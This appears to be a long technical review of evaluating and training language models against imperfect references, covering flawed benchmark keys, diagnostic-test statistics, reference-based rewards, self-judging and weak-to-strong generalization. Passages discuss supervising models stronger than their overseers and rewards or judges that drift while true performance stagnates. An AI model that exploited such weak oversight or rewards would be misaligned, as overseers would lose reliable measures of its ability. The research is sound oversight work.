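The model's true accuracy is 78%, but it scores 74% against the faulty key. An auditor who rechecks only its 260 apparent failures will find 60 correct answers and raise the score to 80%. This is two points too high, because the auditor never sees the 20 questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

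The auditor will also find that the key is wrong on 80 of the 260 questions, or 31%. That figure doesn't apply to the whole exam, where the key is wrong on 10% of questions. Likewise, OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 struggled with. Without a check of the other 362, we can infer only that at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed. This was enough to justify abandoning the benchmark, but an auditor who used the findings to correct a model's score would miss any test that is too lenient. A bad patch that passes a weak test counts as a success, so the engineers wouldn't have reviewed that problem.

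An audit based on one model's failures can also be unfair to other models. In the example, another model that correctly answers those 20 unchecked questions still loses two points after the audit.

FutureHouse avoided this problem by checking a whole category of questions. Zhai and colleagues also had specialists review every question, but they paid extra attention to the ones that models failed, which could have introduced a milder version of the problem.

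### Rechecking some of the agreements

The simplest remedy is to recheck a random sample of the answers that match the key. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003) describes rechecking every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, then extrapolating from that sample to all the agreements.

In the exam example, if the auditor rechecks one in five of the 740 answers that match the key, the sample should contain about 4 of the 20 shared mistakes. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 20, and subtracting that from the 800 answers marked correct gives the true accuracy of 78%. The accuracy estimate is uncertain because it depends on a handful of errors, but with 148 answers rechecked its standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. For the chlamydia data, Alonzo and Pepe calculated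 that rechecking half of the samples that both tests had cleared, rather than all of them, would increase the standard error of the sensitivity by 15%.

For software, this would mean reading a random sample of the patches that passed and checking whether they solve the problem. The method assumes that the reviewers judge correctly. That is plausible for most patches, but specialists couldn't settle 689 of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

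When no perfect check exists, Alonzo and Pepe suggest building a better reference from several imperfect ones. For example, a patient might count as infected if either culture or a DNA test is positive. White and colleagues found only six studies that established a new reference standard for a specific condition, and five of them combined tests in this way. The combination can't include the test under evaluation, because that test's results would then be part of the standard used to judge it. Similarly, experts who correct an answer key should reach their own answers before they see any model's.

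### Estimating accuracy without a reference

Latent class analysis uses no reference at all. It treats the truth as hidden and works backwards from the pattern of agreement among several tests. Let p be the share of patients who are infected, φₖ the sensitivity of test k, and θₖ its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. For three tests with results y₁, y₂ and y₃, each 1 for positive or 0 for negative, the probability of a given pattern is

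P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = p ∏ φₖ^yₖ (1 − φₖ)^(1 − yₖ) + (1 − p) ∏ θₖ^(1 − yₖ) (1 − θₖ)^yₖ.

The first term covers infected patients and the second healthy ones. A computer searches for the values that make the observed results most likely. On the chlamydia data, this gave an infection rate of 8.1%, between the 7.1% found by culture alone and the 9.0% found by culture and the DNA test together.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes conditional independence, meaning that among infected patients, a miss by one test doesn't make a miss by another more likely, and the same holds for false positives among healthy patients. Results from three tests aren't enough to check this assumption. Three yes/no results make eight possible patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. Estimating the model's seven unknowns uses all of these numbers.

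In an extreme example from Alonzo and Pepe, half of all patients are infected, and three tests each detect the same 80% of them with no false positives. All three tests are therefore positive for 40% of patients and negative for 60%. A model that assumes the tests err independently fits these results best with 40% of patients infected and all three tests perfect, even though one in six of the patients who tested negative is infected.

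An evaluator could run the same analysis on the answers of several language models, but the independence assumption is even less plausible for them, because language models that get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. The analysis would then treat their shared errors as correct answers. Adding more language models makes it possible to use more complicated versions of the analysis that allow some dependence, but these require other assumptions. The final FDA guidance warns that different statistical models can fit the same data equally well and give very different accuracy estimates, and it recommends reporting the results of several.

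### A fair umpire

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether the system is better than its reference. This is easier than measuring the system's accuracy, because where the two agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. In the exam example, the model is right and the key wrong on 60 questions, and the reverse is true on 180. The key is therefore ahead by 120 questions, or 12 points, regardless of how many of the 740 shared answers are correct.

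The FDA likewise accepts that perfectly checking the cases where two tests disagree can show which test is right more often, though it says this can't show by how much. That is true of sensitivity and specificity, because calculating them requires knowing how many people are infected. For an exam, checking the disagreements is enough to calculate the difference in overall accuracy.

The check doesn't even have to be perfect, which is why Glasziou and colleagues proposed their "fair umpire". Suppose the umpire picks the right side with probability u, whichever side that is, and the model is right in a share x of the disagreements that have a right side. The umpire will then favour the model in a share

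ux + (1 − u)(1 − x)

of them. If u is above one half, this share is above one half exactly when x is. Here x is 60/240, or 25%, so an umpire who is right 80% of the time sides with the model in 35% of cases and correctly puts the key ahead.

A biased umpire can reverse the result. If it recognises the model's correct answers 90% of the time but the answer key's only 30% of the time, it will favour the model in 75% of cases. A language model that makes the same mistakes as the model under test could easily have this bias.

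Glasziou and colleagues also suggest using exposure to a cause of the disease as the umpire. For chlamydia, researchers might check whether patients who test positive only on the new test are more likely to have an infected partner than patients who test negative on both. Exposure is weak evidence about any one patient, but comparing it across many patients can show whether the extra detections are real.

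For a disputed patch, engineers could write new tests from the problem description, without seeing the model's patch or the developer's. An experiment could settle some disputed science questions. A literature search is a weaker check if the question's author and the model relied on the same papers.

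## Language models trained against reference answers

A model trained to score well against reference answers that contain mistakes may learn the mistakes. Whether it can still surpass those answers depends on how much of each one the training makes it copy.

### Training that stops at the reference

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* and proved that it has a ceiling. The method starts with a language model and a set of prompts with reference answers. In each round, the current model answers every prompt, and training produces a new model that can tell those answers from the references. The new model then writes the answers for the next round.

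Let p_t(y | x) be the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, and p(y | x) the same for the new model. With y as the reference answer and y′ as the current model's own answer, training minimises the average of

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = λ log [p(y | x) / p_t(y | x)] − λ log [p(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x)].

The margin m is positive when the new model has raised the probability of the reference by a larger factor than the probability of its predecessor's answer. A larger margin means a smaller loss. A larger value of the constant λ gives smaller steps.

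If the current model already gives every answer exactly as often as the references do, then y and y′ come from the same distribution, and the average margin is zero for any new model. Because ℓ is convex (it curves upwards), the average loss is then at least ℓ(0) = log 2. A model that stays the same has a margin of zero on every pair and achieves this minimum, so no change can lower the average loss.

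If the model's distribution differs from that of the references, moving the model towards the references makes the average margin positive. With a suitable λ, this brings the loss below log 2, so training continues. It stops only when the two distributions match exactly.

The same mathematics shows what would happen to a model that was already better. In the ideal case, the next model's probability for an answer is proportional to

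p_t(y | x) × [p_data(y | x) / p_t(y | x)]^(1/λ),

where p_data is the references' distribution. Suppose the references answer some question correctly 70% of the time and the model 90% of the time. With λ = 2, one round lowers the model to 82%, the next to 77%, and further rounds bring it down towards 70%.

A model at this ceiling could still beat a typical reference by always choosing its most probable answer, which is correct in this example. The chess models similarly outplayed the people they had learned from.

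Four rounds of SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six tests from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3 and the last two about 1.0 between them. These shrinking gains fit the theory. The references came from a dataset of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human. The ceiling was therefore another language model, which they didn't test, so we can't tell how close the trained model came to it.

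One of their examples shows how imitation can make an answer worse. The question was how most commuters in Southampton travel, and the original model's answer was that 55% go by car. The reference answer was buses, and after one round of training the model's answer was public transport. Most British commuters outside London drive, so the first answer was probably right that most go by car, even if the percentage was made up.

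Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits the model's performance, and suggest a target that changes during training. They took the idea of self-play from Go, but in Go the rules determine the winner, while in SPIN the reference always counts as the better answer.

### What four rewards hold fixed

Reinforcement learning gives the model more freedom. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Developers can compute the reward from a reference in at least four ways.

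| Reward | Tied to the reference | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Wording, length and content | Very little |
| Probability of the reference answer | The answer and how it is written | The reasoning |
| Match on the final answer | The answer | The reasoning and the wording |
| Rubric written from the reference | The points on the list | Everything else |

*BLEUBERI* uses BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, as the reward. This works better than BLEU's reputation suggests. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on four instruction-following tests from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 achieved by training with a reward model based on human preferences. Most of the training prompts were writing tasks, and BLEU agreed poorly with human preferences on maths, where correct answers can look very different from each other.

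The best model doesn't necessarily write the best references for this reward. A student trained on references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first on a public leaderboard at the time, scored only 34.6, probably because the references were too long. They averaged 670 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the student could write at most 512 during training, so even a good answer couldn't match a typical reference.

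*Probability of the reference answer.* Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, let the model write its own reasoning z and then insert the reference answer y\*. The reward in their method, VeriFree, is the probability the model gives to that answer:

reward = p(y\* | x, z).

If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from an exact-match test. Reasoning that makes the reference answer 30% likely would pass that test in 30% of attempts, while VeriFree gives it a reward of 0.3 every time, so the reward is less noisy.

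The two rewards differ when there are several ways to write the answer. If the reference is "8/5" and the model is equally likely to write "8/5" or "1.6", it gets half the reward for reasoning that is always right. Adding equivalent answers to the training data improved results slightly.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the individual tokens in the reference answer, to keep one unexpected word from ruining the score. It also subtracts the score the reference answer would get without any reasoning, so reasoning earns a reward only if it raises the score. The resulting model averaged 53.6 on seven tests, compared with 52.6 for one trained with rule-based answer checking and 49.4 for VeriFree. Zhou and colleagues had found that VeriFree matched or beat a separate checking model in most of their own comparisons, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend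 on the base model and the training data.

Rewarding a match on the final answer lets a model find a shorter or more reliable method than the official solution's. It also gives full marks for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds penalties for spurious steps in maths solutions.

A wrong reference answer does the most damage when the model sometimes makes the same mistake. If the model never gives that wrong answer, all its attempts get zero reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. If one attempt in ten gives it, that attempt gets the reward and the mistake becomes more common.

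*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model turn each reference into a weighted list of criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Its instructions describe the reference as ideal "but not necessarily exhaustive". A response can satisfy the list in different words and add a better idea without losing points, but the idea earns nothing if no criterion covers it. Once a model meets every criterion, the reward can't guide it any further. If the reference reaches the wrong conclusion, that conclusion may become an essential criterion.

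### A judge that can see the reference

Many requests, such as "help me write a difficult email", have no final answer to match. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave references to an LLM judge and used its choices for training.

The researchers first tested whether references improved the judge. Using GPT-4o's answers as references, eleven open models each chose the better response in 1,385 pairs that people had already judged. The models agreed with people 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% using the researchers' best prompt without references and 72.3% using an older prompt.

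The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the prompt's instructions for using the reference. Two earlier prompts that supplied the same references with less guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. Weaker judges gained more. Mistral 7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9% and one Qwen model got slightly worse. When GPT-4o judged with its own answers as references, its accuracy rose only from 86.8% to 87.6%.

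Shi and colleagues also report that human-edited references help strong judges, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 86.8% to 88.4% on 319 deliberately misleading pairs. But an expert had edited the references for only 23 pairs, all chosen because GPT-4o had misjudged them. New references for those pairs could hardly lower its score, so part of the gain may come from the selection. Three other judges improved by similar amounts, which is better evidence that the references help, though the same pairs may be difficult for them too.

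### From better judge to better model

Shi and colleagues trained two small models, based on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in two stages. They first trained the models to imitate answers to 60,000 prompts from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Generating these answers cost about $40.

In the second stage, each small model generated five new answers per prompt and judged all ten possible pairs itself, with DeepSeek's answer as a reference, for a total of 600,000 comparisons. The best and worst answers to each prompt then became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

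Shi and colleagues tested the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the model wins, so a model can do better than the GPT-4 answers it is compared with.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
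| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO with ROUGE (word overlap) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO with a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Then DPO with itself as judge, no references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO with itself as judge, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
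| DeepSeek-V3, source of the references | 84.8 | 94.9 | 84.8 | 94.9 |

The judge with references beat both similarity metrics by a wide margin and roughly matched the reward model, which required training on preference data. But most of the improvement in the second stage didn't require references. On AlpacaEval, Llama gained 13.6 points by judging itself without references and another 5.6 when given them. For Qwen on Arena-Hard, references added only 2.3 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

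References helped both models substantially on coding and maths. On creative tasks, they helped Qwen less, perhaps because using a reference well is harder when many different answers would be good.

### Did any model pass its source?

Neither of these small models outscored DeepSeek-V3. The Llama model came closest on AlpacaEval, 11.7 points behind, and the Qwen model came closest on Arena-Hard, 20.8 points behind. The difference in size is probably the main reason. The judge's prompt could also have held back a stronger student, because it discourages extraneous content that goes beyond the reference, and a judge might treat a useful addition as extraneous.

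Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker source that would have been easier to surpass. The final model scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 on Arena-Hard. They don't give GPT-4o-mini's own scores on these tests, so it is unclear whether the final model surpassed it.

BLEUBERI trained one of its Qwen models against references written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and evaluated both models on the same four tests, so the trained model can be compared directly with the model that wrote its references.

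| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v1 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 63.5 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 51.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen trained on Llama's references | 68.7 | 23.9 | 11.9 | 63.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama, source of the references | 65.7 | 24.9 | 5.8 | 64.2 | 40.1 |

The student outscored its source by 1.8 points on average, although it was slightly behind on two of the four tests. This can happen even when no answer can earn a higher reward than a copy of the reference. The student never became a perfect copy, and it had abilities from a different base model. It may have learned from the references how to follow instructions while still using what it already knew. A small lead in one training run is weak evidence, but it shows that limiting the reward in this way doesn't necessarily limit the student's ability to that of its source.

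### Rewards without references

Training without reference answers avoids the mistakes in them, but it can reinforce the model's own mistakes. TTRL, a 2025 method, has a model answer each question many times and rewards the attempts that match the most common answer.

Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70 out of 100 questions, and it gives that answer 60% of the time on each of those questions. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives that answer 50% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. The table shows what happens if training makes the model always give its most common answer.

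| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get the reward | 57% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 70 questions | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 30 questions | 20% | 0% |
| Accuracy overall | 48% | 70% |

The model improves a lot, but only to the level a majority vote would have reached without training. It also stops producing the right answers it used to give on the other 30 questions. If the most common answer had been wrong on 70 questions and right on 30, accuracy would have fallen from 32% to 30% while the reward still rose to 100%. The reward therefore can't show whether the model is getting better.

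In real training, what a model learns from one question can help or hurt it on others, so the results could be better or worse than in this example.

Yu and colleagues tested a TTRL model that had trained on the questions of MATH-500, a maths test, without seeing the answers. It scored 82.1% on that test, compared with 63.0% for the base model and 78.0% for RLPR. Across all seven tests, however, it averaged 50.4 and RLPR averaged 53.6. The two models had trained on different questions, so this isn't a clean comparison of their rewards, but it shows why a test should use questions that the model hasn't trained on.

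*Compute as Teacher* (2025) replaces the vote with a synthesised answer, used as a pseudo-reference. For maths, the model is rewarded when its final answer matches the pseudo-reference's. For open-ended tasks, the original model turns the pseudo-reference into yes/no criteria. The synthesised answer doesn't have to be the most common one, so it could correct some majority mistakes. But if it contains a mistake that the model can't recognise, that mistake could become a criterion for every later attempt.

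Self-judging has a similar weakness. If a model has learned a false claim and prefers responses that repeat it, training on its own preferences makes those responses more common. The updated model may then prefer the false claim even more strongly when it judges the next round. The same can happen with a seemingly harmless preference, such as one for long or confident answers.

Shi and colleagues' reference-free results show that self-judging can work well for one round. But the models had already learned from DeepSeek's answers. They also judged all the training pairs before DPO began, so the judge could not drift along with the student, and the results don't show what would happen after ten rounds.

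In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that models, task generators and judges may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines. The warning is general, and experiments would be needed to determine how quickly this happens and for which tasks.

### How to test for improvement

A valid test needs a measure that is independent of both the training references and the model that wrote them. Similarity to new references from the same source would still favour imitation. A judge from the same model family might share the source's preferences. This is a concern for the GPT-4o-mini experiment because GPT-4o was the judge on Arena-Hard.

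Showing that the student has surpassed its source also requires testing both on the same questions, none of which were in the training data. A large gain over the starting model isn't enough. Shi and colleagues' main experiment compares the student with its source in this way, but SPIN's results don't include such a comparison.

To test whether the reward caused the gain, BLEUBERI trained two Qwen models with random rewards as a control, because earlier work had found that random rewards could improve some Qwen models at maths. On instruction following, they raised the larger model's score only from 34.3 to 35.3 and lowered the smaller model's from 30.1 to 25.8. The much larger gains from BLEU therefore came from the references.

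*BLEUBERI* also checked individual claims in the models' answers against web search results. On a test of long factual answers, the BLEU-trained model scored 89.0 and the one trained with a reward model scored 87.0. On history questions the scores were 54.2 and 50.5, and on questions about recent facts they were nearly equal. This check can give credit for true statements missing from the reference. To show that a student had surpassed its source, the researchers would have to run the source's answers through the same check.

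For tasks without checkable facts, people can compare the student's answers with the source's without knowing which is which. BLEUBERI's human evaluation compared two students on 120 prompts, with two of the paper's co-authors as annotators. A sample of that size can't reliably detect a preference weaker than about 59% to 41%. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference takes around 400 comparisons, even with no ties.

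## Weak models supervising strong ones

If AI systems become better than people at a task, people may still have to train them on it using labels worse than the systems could produce themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI built a small-scale version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a weak language model label the training data for a much stronger one, then checked whether the strong model copied the weak one's errors or outperformed it.

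They trained three models for each task. A small model, the weak supervisor, learned from correct labels on half of the data and then labelled the other half, with some mistakes. A large model, the student, learned only from those weak labels. Another copy of the large model learned from correct labels, and its score served as the ceiling, meant to represent everything the large model can do on the task. The student's result is the performance gap recovered,

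PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 82% and the ceiling model 85%, the student has recovered 12 of the 15 points between supervisor and ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.8. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1.

### Agreement or ground truth

The student's score could measure agreement with the weak labels it learned from or with the correct labels. The table shows how three students of the 70% supervisor would score under each measure on a yes/no test.

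| Student | Accuracy | Agreement with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| Student from the example | 82% | 52% to 88% | 0.8 |
| Always right | 100% | 70% | 2 |

Agreement puts the copy first. The 82% student reaches 88% agreement only if the supervisor makes every mistake that it makes.

PGR doesn't reward imitation, because it is calculated by scoring the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against ground truth that the student never saw. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people training a superhuman model would have no such labels. Researchers can therefore use PGR to test a method on stand-in tasks with known answers, but they couldn't calculate it on the tasks the method is for. Burns and colleagues also checked students against the ground truth many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about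 half of the language tasks out of that process.

### Results by task

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss raised it from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap between models |
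| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the responses alone, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students outscored their supervisors in almost every setting. The poor result on preferences matters most in practice, because companies train chatbots with models that predict preferences. In chess, some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning, so outscoring the supervisor doesn't prove that a student learned anything useful from it.

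### How much the student copies

Burns and colleagues also measured imitation by how often the student agreed with the supervisor. After ordinary fine-tuning, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. On a yes/no task, this can happen only if the supervisor also made more than half of the student's mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. But they still picked up some of these mistakes as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop captured only about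 a third of that gain.

The confidence loss discourages imitation by letting the student's own opinion into the training target. For each question,

target = (1 − α) × w + α × h,

where w is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and h is the student's current answer rounded to 1 or 0. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the supervisor what the task is.

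With this loss, students agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few settings, students agreed with the weak labels less often than with the correct ones, which they had never seen. On a yes/no task, that means they repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. However, the loss is a form of self-training, so it reinforces a student's wrong answers as well as its right ones. It also rounds the student's answers so that half of each batch are yes, which suits these datasets because the researchers had balanced them.

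The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes matters as much as the number. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues made weak labels by flipping correct ones at random, and students became much more accurate than the labels. When equally accurate labels came from a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on them. In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"). Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

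The analogy between small models and human supervisors has two serious problems. The large models had never learned to predict small models' errors, but a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human errors. The large models had also read a lot of text by people who knew the answers, while a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

### What the ceiling hides

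A student with a higher PGR isn't always more accurate. In a side experiment on image recognition, a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy taught two students. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 0.42.

PGR also counts ability the student had before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) therefore uses the untrained student's score as the baseline for recovery, instead of the teacher's. The table compares the two measures for a 13-billion-parameter student and a 1-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, averaged over five multiple-choice tests.

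| Model | Score | PGR | Recovery from the untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1 | 0 | |
| Student, untrained | 73.8 | 0.81 | 0% |
| Student, random weak labels | 74.7 | 0.83 | 12% |
| Student, filtered weak labels | 80.9 | 0.99 | 96% |
| Student, correct labels | 81.2 | 1 | 100% |

A student that learned nothing from the teacher would have a PGR of 0.81, so the 0.83 for the random weak labels is much less impressive.

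The ceiling is only as reliable as the labels used to set it. Suppose people mislabel 10% of the questions in both the training and test data.

| Model | Truly right | Wrong, and label wrong | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 72% | 4% | 70% |
| Student | 88% | 1% | 80% |
| Ceiling model | 84% | 6% | 86% |

The ceiling model has learned some of the labellers' habitual mistakes, which the test labels count as correct. The student is the most accurate of the three models, but its PGR is only 10/16, or 0.63. Measured against the truth, its PGR would be 16/12, or 1.33. The preference task is especially vulnerable to this problem, because its "correct" label is the response a person preferred.

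A PGR above 1 is hard to interpret for the same reason. The student may be exceptionally good, or the ceiling may be too low because of bad labels, poor training or chance. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found recovery above 100% on their own measure in three of eight comparisons, but only one of the eight students was significantly better than its counterpart trained on the official labels. They suggest that their filter keeps easier examples, which may be better to learn from, and that some weak labels were better than the official ones.

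PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 85%, a one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 0.07. With a supervisor at 84%, the same error changes it by 1. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses a similar ratio, warns that values can become arbitrarily large when the floor and the ceiling are close. It averages the underlying scores before calculating the ratio, which reduces the noise.

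### When disagreement means improvement

Under certain conditions, the student's disagreement with its teacher reveals how much it has improved, with no need for ground truth. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

E(student, truth) ≤ E(weak, truth) − E(student, weak),

where E is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. The last term is the misfit, the error the student still makes on the weak labels after training. The student improves on its teacher by at least this amount if four conditions hold:

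- The task is to predict a number, and squared error measures success.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This is true when training adjusts only a model's last linear layer.
- One function in the set matches the truth exactly.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels over all possible data, and not just over a sample.

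The proof is geometric. In a simple example, the student can only choose points on a horizontal line. The truth is on that line, and the weak labels are 2 units to the right of the truth and 1 unit above it, so their squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. The student picks the point on the line nearest the weak labels, which is directly below them, so its squared error is 4 and the misfit is 1. The student drops the part of the teacher's error that it can't reproduce and keeps the rest. If it could reproduce all of the error, the misfit and the guaranteed gain would both be zero, similar to what happened in the experiment with reproducible mistakes.

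Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite data and an imperfect match with the truth, with extra error terms. In experiments on predicting the properties of molecules, gains closely tracked misfit. They suggest subtracting each student's misfit from its teacher's error and choosing the student with the lowest result. This picked the best of eight students on two datasets and the fourth best on a third. The rule still needs some ground truth to calculate the teacher's error. For two of the three chosen students, the result, which is supposed to be an upper limit on the student's squared error, was negative. Squared error can't be negative, so the extra error terms weren't small.

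*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification. It also relaxes the convexity condition by studying mixtures of k strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows.

The condition that the student can represent the truth is the hardest to do without. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases with the same inputs, teacher and student, and therefore the same misfit of 1. In one, the student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's because it dropped a mistake in the labels. In the other, its error is 1 higher because it dropped something true. Telling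 the two cases apart requires some correct labels, however much unlabelled data is available, and Li and Cai calculate how many.

Other theoretical work from 2026 shows how much the outcome depends on the details of training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, for one class of simple neural networks, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, but that under some conditions the student doesn't improve at all. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student can always improve on its teacher's scaling law (the rate at which error falls with more resources) if most of the teacher's error is variance, the part that would change with a different training sample. This holds even if the student is no bigger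 than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher can beat it, though in some cases only if the number of weak labels falls within a limited range.

For language models, researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require ground truth. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines students that are confidently wrong where the teacher is weakest. In four training pipelines, the variance of the student's predictions was a more useful warning than how closely they varied with the teacher's. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with scarce or noisy rewards. They found that models whose training reward quickly levelled off had memorised instead of learning, while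 the reward kept rising for much longer in models that generalised.

### Choosing which labels to use

A student doesn't have to learn from every weak label. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether the student can already answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is at least 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows PGR for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student with the much smaller GPT-2 as its teacher.

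| Training | Science questions (SciQ) | Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| All weak labels, confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Selective | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The selective method did best on all three, while the confidence loss made the student worse than its teacher on BoolQ. But the selective student scored only 68.6% on BoolQ, compared with 64.9% for the teacher and a ceiling of 89.9%.

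Training the classifier also requires ground truth, which came from ARC, a separate set of science questions. Lang and colleagues call its ability to generalise promising, but it depends heavily on the task. On a measure where guessing gives 50%, the classifier scored 89% on SciQ and 80% on CosmosQA, but 48% on maths word problems. The student also did much worse on the maths problems than on the other two sets, and a supervisor would most need to know whether to trust the student on hard tasks.

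Trust functions, the filters that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use, evaluate the teacher instead. A small network predicts from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is right, and the student trains only on the answers it rates most likely to be right. One teacher scored only 52.6% on general-knowledge tests, but 98% of the labels that the filter kept were correct.

On competition maths, where the teacher solved only 4% of the test problems, the filter made much less difference. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 18.9% before training. Training raised this to 26.0% with randomly chosen answers from the teacher, 26.6% with filtered answers and 27.4% with correct answers. The filter learned from correct labels on other datasets, and it worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

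### Nine automated researchers

Because PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, AI agents can search for better methods on their own. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a vaguely worded research direction, and the agents shared findings and code. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

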